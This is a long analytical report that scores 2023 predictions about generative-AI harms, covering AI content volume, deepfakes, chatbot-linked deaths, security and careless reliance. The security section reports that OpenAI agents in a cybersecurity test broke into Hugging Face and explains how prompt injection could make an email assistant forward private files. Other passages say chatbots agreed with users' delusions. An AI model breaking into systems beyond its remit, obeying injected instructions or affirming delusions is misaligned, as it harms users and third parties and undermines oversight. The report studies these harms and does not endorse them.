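The gap between how much AI content is uploaded and how much of it reaches people is clearest in music, because a streaming service can count both. Deezer, a French service, has run its own detector on every new track since the start of 2025. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day that January. *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement (Wendel, 2026), reports that the number had risen to nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of what people streamed.

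Even that figure overstates how much people listened to AI music. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means someone had automated accounts play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same was true in 2026, genuine listening to AI music made up less than half a per cent of all streams.

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* give earlier figures, from which one can work out how many other tracks arrived each day:

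| Date | AI tracks per day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |

The last column hardly changes. AI music added to what musicians were already uploading, and there is no sign in these months that they had begun to give up uploading their own.

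Comparing uploads with streams is a little unfair to AI music, since most new songs by people also get few listeners, and streams include decades of old favourites. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which partly explains their low streaming figure. It sells its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that filtering works.

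Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of people who stream music thought they had none. One track in a library of hundreds is consistent with AI music making up a tiny share of listening, but it had still reached most of these listeners, usually without their knowledge.

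### Do search engines filter AI text as well?

Graphite found that AI made about half of new articles, but only 14 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results. People had written 82 per cent of the articles that the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity cited (UTS (2026) summarises both findings). Google may bury AI text much as Deezer hides AI music, but these figures don't establish that it does.

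The comparison doesn't establish that, because search results include articles of every age. Pew found the same kind of gap, 10 per cent of all pages against over a third of recent ones, without using a search engine. A better test would compare AI and human articles published in the same month on the same subjects. Graphite also sells advice on ranking well in searches, so its customers care a great deal about the answer.

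Links between sites provide a more neutral measure. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are themselves. AI had written or edited 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent on the least central ones, which were mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages. The two lowest tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021.

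Those figures put AI's share of the pages a random clicker would see at roughly 15 to 21 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of all pages. This estimate weights each tier by the time the clicker would spend there, and it is a range because the paper's main text gives exact shares for only some tiers. This suggests that AI text is somewhat less visible than its volume would imply, but far less hidden than AI music on Deezer. Real people mostly follow search results and feeds rather than random links, so records of what they actually open would give a better estimate.

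### Scientific papers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their papers on arXiv, a free website, before peer review. A flood of machine-written papers should show up there first, but none had by the end of 2025. Contaldi (2026) examined three decades of monthly submissions and found that growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, because of a boom in research about AI. Outside computer science, submissions kept growing at their usual 8 per cent a year until 2025.

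Then the numbers jumped. Since December 2025, submissions outside computer science have run 17 per cent above trend, and in September 2026 the site received a record 40,363 papers, or about 1,350 a day. In mathematics, submissions doubled within a year. Contaldi links the jump to the release of AI agents that could work by themselves for long periods. The timing fits, and the increase was largest in formal and theoretical fields, where an agent needs no laboratory. But the size of the increase in each field didn't match how many of its researchers said they used AI tools, which is a reason for some caution about the cause. (Contaldi had an AI agent collect the data, analyse it and write the first draft.)

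The text of the papers changed as well. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested one random proof from each paper in a sample covering every month since 2018, using a detector for machine-written mathematics set to wrongly flag only one human-written proof in 10,000. The detector flagged 17.6 per cent of proofs by August 2026, compared with 0.008 per cent in papers from three years before ChatGPT. Because false flags are so rare, the true share is more likely to be higher than lower.

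A flagged proof can still be correct, and some of the extra papers probably contain real results that AI helped to find. The count measures how much more there is to check, which is a burden even when the work is good.

### Why the inbox is harder to judge

Email is different because sending junk was almost free long before ChatGPT. A spammer could already write one message and send it to a million people. If the same spammer now has a chatbot write a million versions, AI's share of the spammer's mail goes from nothing to 100 per cent, but nobody receives an extra message. So even an accurate count of AI-written spam would not show that inboxes had flooded.

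For recipients, the important measure is how many unwanted messages get past the filter. AI could help spammers evade filters by varying their wording, since identical messages are easy to block, but email providers can also use AI to improve their filters. The fall in phishing complaints to the FBI does not suggest a flood, though people rarely report ordinary junk. Settling the question would require weekly counts of junk messages reaching a typical inbox before and after 2022, along with some evidence that AI caused the change.

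Product reviews pose a similar problem. Sellers bought fake reviews before chatbots existed, and many reviews are too short for a detector to judge. A shop's records, which might show hundreds of reviews from new accounts on one day, are better evidence of fakery than the wording of the reviews.

### Is AI-made text spam?

All the web figures count text that AI edited as well as text it wrote. If the owner of a dog-walking business asks a chatbot to tidy up the home page, that page counts towards the 24 per cent even though it isn't spam. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help people write in a second language, summarise complicated documents and translate information into languages in which little is available. If most AI text is of this kind, "flood" describes the quantity fairly but suggests a harm that may not exist.

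To test for that harm, they used an AI model to extract factual claims from their sampled pages and hired 50 people to check them. The share of false claims didn't rise in the months when AI text was more common, though most of the American adults they surveyed believed it did. The test is fairly weak because it compares only 33 monthly averages. It could have missed a small effect, but it should have picked up a very large rise in misinformation. A steady error rate on a larger web still means more false statements in total, along with more true ones.

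The researchers did find that AI text is more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between two AI-made sites was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites. That is a third higher, but both numbers are very low. AI-made pages were also about twice as positive in tone. A reader comparing hotels or vitamin pills could learn less if every page is cheerful and makes the same points, though neither measure shows how much less.

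Machine-made text could also harm AI itself, since companies train new models on text from the web. Some researchers fear that models will deteriorate if they are trained mostly on other models' output. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether this happens when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web.

### The people who have to read it all

AI made submissions much easier to write but did little to make them easier to judge. Editors, referees and moderators can't ignore a bad submission the way a web user can ignore a bad page, because somebody has to read it to find out that it is worthless. The harm therefore falls heavily on a small number of people, many of them volunteers.

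If a magazine receives 1,000 stories a month and an editor needs five minutes to reject each one, the work takes 83 hours. Another 500 machine-written stories would add 42 hours and give the magazine nothing more to print. A detector with the error rates in the earlier example would remove 450 of the 500, but it would also reject 50 stories by honest writers, a serious loss for a magazine that exists to discover new writers.

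Checking submissions is harder in specialist fields. A wrong proof can look right, and a mathematician may need days to find the gap. Maintainers of free software have the same difficulty with reports of security flaws. A chatbot can describe an imaginary flaw in seconds, but someone has to try to reproduce it because ignoring the report might leave a real flaw open. arXiv's volunteer moderators were already struggling with growing numbers of submissions before the jump of 2026, and the site had brought in automatic classifiers to help them, according to *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026).

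AI companies can do little about this. As Narayanan and Kapoor observed, OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse to write disinformation, but it can't stop students from asking for essays. Requests for short stories or bug reports look just as harmless. Most remedies, such as bans, submission limits or small fees, are therefore up to the recipients. A fee of a dollar a month put off many users of a voice-cloning service, which suggests that even a tiny fee might work. But it would also deter beginners, and people in countries where a dollar is worth more.

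### How much of the flood arrived?

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent of online content "may" be synthetic by 2026 (Europol) | Cannot be scored |
| 90 per cent "will be" (the headline) | Over-predicted for text |
| AI text will flood the web | Borne out by the scoring date for new pages |
| A tidal wave of misinformation will overrun society (Marcus) | Over-predicted, as far as web pages go |
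| Machine-written papers will flood science | Early |
| AI-written junk will flood inboxes | Cannot be scored |
| It will be hard to find anything else | Over-predicted |

The warning about volume was more accurate than the election warning. By mid-2025, more than a third of new English-language sites were at least partly AI-made, well above the quarter used earlier to illustrate a flood. AI tracks also passed a quarter of Deezer's uploads that year. People who thought cheaper text would make little difference to the web underestimated how much of it there would be.

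Marcus gave no date, but he wrote that the first of the wave had already arrived, so it is fair to judge his forecast as near-term. He was right to expect a lot of machine-made text. Most of it seems to have come from people trying to save time or make money, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction suggested, and it was apparently no less accurate than the text around it. His warning that Stack Overflow would die depended on worthless answers filling the site, which its ban was meant to prevent. Even a steep fall in visitors would be poor evidence for his explanation, since programmers can now ask a chatbot instead.

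It is harder to judge how widely machine-made content reached people, because the sceptics' argument about distribution held in music but only partly on the web. Few people chose to listen to the many AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer. But a person following links in 2026 would have landed on an AI-written or AI-edited page about once in every five to seven clicks.

Machine-made content had done modest harm to ordinary readers by the scoring date. People still wrote most web pages, and the most central sites had the least AI text. But editors, moderators and others who must read whatever arrives had a real problem from the first weeks of ChatGPT. The evidence is a handful of cases, so the size of the problem is uncertain, though the growth in scientific papers suggests that it became much worse in 2026.

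## Which harms did the 2023 debate miss or underrate?

The famous warnings of 2023 said little about editors and moderators being overwhelmed by AI-generated submissions. They also passed over four worse harms, which became serious without being central to the debate: sexual deepfakes, damage to people who confide in chatbots, security failures in AI systems, and careless reliance on AI's answers. Some people were already worried about each of these in 2023.

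### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes were already circulating in 2023. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak that year, according to academic research cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Yet neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement mentions them, and Narayanan and Kapoor left them off their list of "real" harms.

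Specialists gave sexual deepfakes more attention. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). That May, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, published a long report on generative AI's harms, including impersonation (EPIC, 2023). But EPIC's sequel a year later, *Generating Harms*, by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, opened with elections and compared AI's effect on them to a wrecking ball. None of its four chapters on harms is about sexual deepfakes. Its publication in an election year may explain the order, but even specialists in present harms were focused mainly on elections.

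The best evidence on victims comes from household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or carer, carried out in 11 countries. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, used them to estimate that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The rate was one child in 25 in some of the countries, though this figure is often repeated as if it applied everywhere. Some children will have misunderstood the question, while others were too ashamed to answer honestly or never learned that a fake existed. The estimate could be wrong by a wide margin, but this form of abuse would still be very common.

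The IWF's counts are much smaller, and their growth rate depends on what is counted. The figures below come from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made images and videos together | About 7,000 (calculated) | 8,029 | Up 14% |
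| AI-made videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Reports that contained realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

The rise is therefore either 14 per cent or more than 26,000 per cent, depending on the measure. If the first row includes all the videos, still pictures fell by about a third, so offenders may have been switching to video as the tools improved. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports that year, according to its *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, and AI-made material appeared in only about one in 635 of them. But hotline figures mostly cover material that circulates online. A fake that one pupil makes of another and shares in a class chat may never reach the hotline, which probably explains much of the gap between 8,029 files and 1.2 million children.

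The largest public case began on the scoring date, 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini generated by his company's chatbot, Grok. Users of his social network, X, then asked Grok in huge numbers to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had posted just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

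The campaign group's total is higher partly because it also counted men and children. Its estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Both estimates count images rather than victims, and neither involved checking whether the people pictured were real. Other evidence shows that many were. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing, and they allege that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

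X restricted the tool to paying users on 8 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked it. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that most large AI developers had, to attract users. The company that makes Grok replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

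The sceptics' argument about cheap content worked fairly well for elections but fails for abusive fakes. A few hundred dollars is trivial to a political campaign but a serious obstacle to a 15-year-old with a grudge. Abusers also don't need a large audience, because a fake that reaches thirty classmates can do terrible damage. Grok also provided a large audience to those who wanted one.

### Long conversations with chatbots

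Gary Marcus has the best claim to have foreseen this harm. In August 2022, he predicted that a chatbot would play a part in someone's death and that the cause would be hard to establish. WIRED published the forecast that December in a list of predictions. The first reported case came within months, when a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive if not for those conversations.

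Marcus wrote soon afterwards that the chatbot might have contributed, but that the man was already vulnerable and nobody could know for sure. He expected more such incidents, perhaps hundreds or thousands, but thought misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably affect society more. In 2025, he said the forecast of deaths had been confirmed "more than once", and admitted that he had not foreseen AI-induced delusions.

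Most of the public evidence of harm from chatbots consists of allegations, so "confirmed" is too strong a word. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of his 15-year-old son that April. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October, accusing it of calling its products safe when they encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

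A complaint contains only one side's account. The families say ChatGPT is a defective product, while OpenAI says that it is a service and that the stricter rules on product liability therefore don't apply. A court could decide that question without deciding whether a conversation with ChatGPT caused a death.

Correlations are no more conclusive. The article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that linked heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, but lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots more often. Counting suicides among users can't settle the matter either. If a chatbot had 100 million regular users and 10 in every 100,000 died by suicide each year, roughly the world average, about 10,000 users would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1 per cent, another 100 people would die, a serious harm that would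 be too small to detect in the total.

Clinicians have begun to publish case reports, which are more detailed than news reports but describe few people. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the psychosis, so the chatbot may have worsened the illness without starting it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such cases arise when a vulnerable person uses a system that invents facts and tends to agree with its user, but they call this mechanism provisional. A review of press coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found at least three suicides or attempts to which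 relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had contributed. It also urges caution.

An AI company could get closer to an answer by giving a safer version to randomly chosen users first, then comparing how often people in the two groups reached a crisis. Without such a test, whether Marcus was right depends on how one reads the forecast. It was right in the sense that deaths families blame on a chatbot had clearly occurred by the end of 2025, but we can't yet tell whether a chatbot caused any of them. The risk still deserved far more attention than it got in 2023, when the evidence was one death and a forecast that had just come true.

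### Connected assistants and hacking

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that attackers could hijack AI assistants because an LLM receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. If an assistant with access to someone's email reads a message that tells it to forward private files, it may do so. In AI Snake Oil, they predicted that new risks would come mainly from the thousands of applications that developers were building LLMs into, and that an attacker might even make an assistant shut down other systems.

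Security got much less attention in the debate than propaganda did, though EPIC also listed data breaches. By 2026 AI systems could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and hackers no longer needed to be experts to do serious damage. Bernard and Hendrix report that in July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the state attorneys general cite the incident in their complaints against OpenAI.

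Narayanan and Kapoor had feared harmful actions by AI connected to other software, and this was one, but they pictured an outsider taking over an assistant built on an existing model. Nobody had hijacked these agents, and no model that existed in March 2023 could have done what they did. The pause letter's concern about more powerful systems fits this case better than the critics' reply does.

The total damage is hard to estimate because companies have good reasons to keep a leak quiet, and a firm that discovers a break-in often can't tell whether the intruder used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor identified a real danger, but they didn't say how large it would be or when it would come, so we can't judge how far their warning had come true.

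### Answers that nobody checked

Narayanan and Kapoor considered careless reliance on AI a more real danger than propaganda, but it is easy to overlook. They mentioned a story that had spread on Twitter about a dog whose owner got the right diagnosis from ChatGPT. They argued that a success like this becomes famous, while people never hear about the wrong diagnoses that did harm.

The best-known failures soon appeared in court filings. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judges have since caught many other lawyers doing the same. These errors are unusually easy to catch because opposing lawyers look up the cited cases and are paid to find fault. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax return has no opponent checking the answer, so court filings probably make up a large share of known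 errors but a tiny share of all errors.

Outside court, the consequences can be much worse than a fine. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that she died after ChatGPT advised her on her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The states' complaints also include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. All these claims are still allegations.

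Better models don't necessarily reduce this harm. If the error rate falls by four-fifths but people ask ten times as many questions, the number of wrong answers doubles. People may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right. But a chatbot's medical advice may be better than what some people could otherwise get, and those people don't appear in the lawsuits. The critics were right that careless reliance would become a widespread problem, but we can't tell from these cases whether it has done more harm than good advice has prevented.

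### Institutions and individuals

People in the debate may have missed or underrated these harms because they watched for attacks on institutions and overlooked harm to individuals. The harms from sexual deepfakes and chatbot conversations fit this explanation well. Thousands of journalists and researchers watch a national election, but a girl who finds a sexual deepfake of herself may tell nobody. National totals are a reasonable guide to employment, but they barely reflect harm of this kind.

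But the explanation fails for harms to both individuals and institutions. Fraud hurts individuals, and warnings about it were prominent in 2023. Break-ins mostly hurt organisations, yet security was one of the neglected subjects. Invented citations harm the client, but they also waste the time of courts, which are institutions just as elections are.

Timing seems to better explain why the debate missed or underrated these four harms. All four had real cases by mid-2023: a forum full of sexual deepfakes, a death in Belgium, chatbots that gave away confidential details, and a fined law firm. The famous warnings were mostly about things that hadn't happened yet, and a small existing problem sounds less urgent than a huge imagined one. This explanation involves some hindsight, because the four harms stand out as ones that grew, and plenty of other small problems from 2023 may have stayed small.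 A fairer test would follow every item on a list from the time, such as EPIC's, which also included discrimination and the theft of intellectual property.

Much of the debate also focused on what malicious people would do with AI, and paid less attention to how companies would design the products. Grok's users made the requests, but X chose to put an image editor inside a social network. A chatbot can agree with a user's delusion even when nobody is misusing it. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to making this point in March 2023, when they recommended product-safety and consumer-protection law over a pause. Virginia and Oregon are now suing under their consumer-protection statutes, and the families in San Francisco are relying largely on product liability. Judges will have to decide how far laws written for ordinary goods and services apply to chatbots.

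## Which side predicted too much harm, and which too little?

Misuse warners predicted too much harm more often than any other camp, mostly about elections. Misuse sceptics did better on elections but underestimated how much machine-made text would appear on the web. The other two camps made so few definite claims about the four areas that they are hard to rank.

In the table, "2025" refers to the scoring date and "2026" to the later check. "No scorable claim" applies at both dates and means that a camp's prominent statements either left the subject out or were too vague to judge.

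| Camp | Elections | Jobs | Fraud | Web and inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk warners | No scorable claim | No scorable claim | No scorable claim | No scorable claim |
| Present-harm critics | No scorable claim | 2025: cannot be scored. 2026: the same | 2025: cannot be scored. 2026: the same | 2025: borne out that careless use would outweigh malice. 2026: the same |
| Misuse warners | 2025: over-predicted. 2026: early, where the warning had no date | No scorable claim | 2025: over-predicted an immediate surge. 2026: no annual figures yet | 2025: borne out on volume, over-predicted on misinformation. 2026: the same |
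| Misuse sceptics | 2025: borne out. 2026: under-predicted use, no sign of a large effect | No scorable claim | 2025: borne out that no immediate surge would come. 2026: no annual figures yet | 2025: under-predicted volume, borne out on misinformation. 2026: the same |

The top row is empty because the pause letter's questions about propaganda and jobs weren't forecasts. Its signatories therefore deserve neither credit for the growth of AI text nor blame for the quiet elections. Bengio's warning about propaganda belongs in the third row, with the other warnings about misuse.

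Present-harm critics mostly described harm that already existed, so they made few predictions that could turn out wrong. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm* (2023), for example, accurately listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as existing dangers. On jobs, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said the technology might put many creative workers out of work, according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* (2023). Her claim can't be scored because she said only that this might happen.

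The jobs column is nearly empty for another reason. The warning of mass unemployment within two or three years, one of the biggest over-predictions of 2023, didn't belong to any of the four camps.

### A government forecast with percentages

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, published in October 2023, defined its probability terms as percentage ranges. "Highly likely" meant 80 to 90 per cent, for example, and "unlikely" meant 25 to 35 per cent. Hardly anyone else defined their terms that year. The forecast drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023).

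Six of their forecasts are clear enough to score. The table uses the middle of each range.

| Forecast for the period to 2025 | Wording | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' use of AI makes child sexual abuse images more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 85% | Yes | 0.02 |
| Activists and lone actors use generative AI for political or personal ends | Likely | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
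| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Technological progress slows | Unlikely | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Risks emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certain | 97.5% | Yes | Under 0.01 |

The average score is 0.06, or between 0.03 and 0.09 depending on which end of each range one uses. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. But the questions were fairly easy, and two of them aren't about harm. The last forecast was almost certain to come true, and it did when chatbots appeared to reinforce some users' delusions, a risk the officials hadn't listed.

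The score also depends on which forecasts one leaves out. The officials thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make scams and fraud more frequent and more sophisticated, a forecast they made in the same sentence as the one about abuse images. Nobody can yet tell whether the fraud forecast was right. With it included, the average score over seven forecasts is 0.05 if it was right and 0.15 if it was wrong.

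On elections and the web, where the public argument was loudest, the officials mostly did not use their yardstick. They wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, and the yardstick gives no percentage for "could". They did rank the dangers, expecting crimes such as fraud, hacking and child abuse imagery to do the most harm up to 2025, and risks to politics and society to become equally significant in that time. The ranking of crime looks right, but the forecast for politics and society looks too pessimistic, at least for elections.

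### What the crowd at Metaculus expected

Metaculus is a website that combines people's probabilities for future events into one crowd forecast. Its question *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) was about whether Meta would report an AI-driven network of fake accounts trying to influence the 2024 presidential election. Another, *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), was about whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a defeat on a deepfake. A third, *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), was about whether a deepfake that caused real damage would make the front page of a major news source.

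Two more Metaculus questions covered disasters: *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023) and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). Each could resolve yes only if people widely attributed the event to AI.

The forecasts that these pages display are the final ones, which flatter the crowd. By late December 2024, anyone could see that no defeated politician had blamed a deepfake. Metaculus therefore also publishes a Baseline score, averaged over the whole time a question was open. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, it gives 0 for a constant 50 per cent and 100 for a perfect forecast. For a yes-or-no question, that works out as

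$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 p)$$

where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. The crowd's score on the blamed deepfake was −51.7, which is what someone would have earned by giving "no" a 35 per cent chance throughout. So although the crowd finished at 1 per cent, it did as badly overall as a person who had said 65 per cent from start to finish. The table makes the same conversion for each question.

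| Event | Happened? | Final forecast | Brier score | Equivalent constant forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging deepfake on a front page | Yes | 75% | 0.06 | 62% | 0.15 |
| Meta reports an AI-driven network | No | 66% | 0.44 | 72% | 0.52 |
| Politician blames defeat on a deepfake | No | 1% | 0.00 | 65% | 0.42 |
| AI attack on voting systems | No | 0.1% | 0.00 | 7% | 0.00 |
| Billion-dollar AI cyberattack | No | 0.5% | 0.00 | 3% | 0.00 |
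| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.22 |

Over the whole period, the crowd's forecasts were barely more accurate than answering 50 per cent every time. The crowd predicted too much trouble in elections, as did people who warned about misuse, but it was right to consider spectacular attacks unlikely. Its combined forecasts were still more accurate than its typical member's on all five questions.

The "no" on the Meta question is debatable, because Meta did catch covert networks using generative AI. The answer seems to have depended on the phrase "AI-driven", since Clegg had described the networks' gains as only incremental. If the site had resolved the question "yes", the crowd's final forecast would have scored 0.12 instead of 0.44. Five questions are also a very small sample, and three of them were about fakes that people notice.

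Metaculus offers little evidence on employment. Its question *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (2024) opened too late to count as a 2023 forecast and attracted only 12 forecasters.

### Scott Alexander's probabilities for 2030

In February 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considered a scenario in which many people's online friends were secretly propaganda bots. He expected this to happen "to a very limited degree or not at all" and attached probabilities to five predictions for 2030:

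- 95 per cent that fewer than a tenth of his readers will have had a good friend for over a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of being one.
- 85 per cent that his readers' median estimate of how many accounts they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots will be 5 per cent or less.
- 60 per cent that this estimate will be 1 per cent or less.
- 90 per cent that humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack, a newsletter platform.
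- 45 per cent that AI will be unable to write posts as good as one of his better ones.

None of these predictions has reached its deadline, so they have no Brier score yet. If the first four come true and the last doesn't, he will score 0.08. The first three also rely on his readers' guesses, and a reader who doesn't realize that a friend is a bot will answer "no".

His reasons are easier to check than his numbers. He argued that there were already more arguments against vaccines than most people would ever read, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about distribution. He also expected fear of a backlash to restrain companies and governments, because someone who learned that an online friend was a Pepsi bot would never buy Pepsi again. A similar fear did restrain Indian campaign consultants in 2024, but the American attack ads of 2026 suggest that this restraint may not last.

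Alexander added that the bots would realistically all be promoting cryptocurrency scams. The FBI's figures on investment fraud support his guess that the money was in cryptocurrency scams, but they don't show that bots ran them.

### Marcus's tidal wave

Gary Marcus called it "almost certain" that misinformation would overrun society, a phrase that means at least 95 per cent on the British probability yardstick. In 2025, he said that the moment he had projected "has arrived" and that he feared AI-made misinformation was doubling rapidly, but he gave no figures.

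His score depends almost entirely on what counts as the wave. Because he put the probability at 97.5 per cent, he scores less than 0.001 if it came and 0.95 if it didn't, where lower is better. AI text did spread across the web by the end of 2025, but researchers found no fall in accuracy. He worded the forecast as being about misinformation overrunning society, so 0.95 is the fairer score.

Some of Marcus's warnings were more cautious. In *Automatic Disinformation Threatens Democracy*, he discussed CounterCloud, an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote articles to rebut existing ones, and warned that elections "may hinge on" such systems. That warning is too tentative to score. He was also right that outsiders would use AI in the American campaign, and he was early to worry about deaths linked to chatbots. His record suggests that he was good at identifying which dangers would appear but tended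 to overstate their size.

### Narayanan and Kapoor grade themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor made their most useful forecast in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), where they assessed several harms separately. They doubted that AI would make disinformation or spear phishing (scam messages tailored to one person) radically more effective, but thought it was making sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning scams worse, and that existing defences were inadequate.

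They thought browser and operating system protections would stop many phishing attacks even after someone clicked a link, whereas a sexual deepfake or a call imitating a relative's voice can do damage without a large audience.

Three of the four judgements held up by the scoring date. The one about voice-cloning scams is uncertain because reported losses to distress calls were still tiny. The list also included sexual deepfakes, which their earlier reply to the pause letter had left out.

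In 2024 they checked only part of their own record. In their LLaMA post, they had doubted predictions of both disinformation and scams, but in their review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they set aside the four financial scams in WIRED's database as a different problem. Separating them was reasonable, because better fakes may well make scams more convincing. But it means that their accurate forecast on elections is no evidence about whether their forecast on fraud was right.

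They were open about other weaknesses. They corrected an early version that said most of the AI uses were not deceptive, when exactly half were, and they acknowledged that the database might be missing many cases. It probably was, so the claim that there were few fakes is a less secure part of their case. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues analysed 231 deepfakes from the American presidential race alone, about three times as many as WIRED listed for the whole world.

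The LLaMA post's claim about cybercrime has held up less well. Readers of AI as Normal Technology had seen reports of criminals using ChatGPT to help write malware, and the two authors replied that a shortage of technical expertise was not what limited cybercrime. By 2026, AI let people without that expertise do serious damage, which suggests that the shortage had mattered more than the two authors thought.

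### Osborne and Cunningham

Michael Osborne, an AI researcher at Oxford University, is the best-known person to have changed sides. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024), in late 2023 he was criticising "AI minimizers" who denied the risk of deepfakes. By mid-2024 he was comparing AI's effect on misinformation to a snowball's effect on the ocean, and he admitted he had changed his mind.

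This account of Osborne comes from an opinion piece arguing that the alarm was exaggerated, so its author had a reason to feature him. If it is accurate, Osborne revised his view before the American election and was right about that year. But he revised it before AI attack ads became common in 2026, so the snowball comparison may now be too dismissive. According to the same article, the researcher Tim Hwang arranged a bet in 2018 on whether a significant deepfake would appear by the end of that year. A bet gives critics a definite claim to check, which most statements from 2023 do not.

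The economist Tom Cunningham made some of the most specific forecasts on the sceptical side. In *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023), he predicted that people would be unable to tell real media from fake by looking at it. He also predicted that deepfakes would not have much influence on politics, though many people assumed that such convincing fakes would. He argued that people would respond by relying more on where a recording came from, as they already did with documents. He found about 15 politically important leaks in the United States over 25 years, only two of which involved forgeries that were widely believed.

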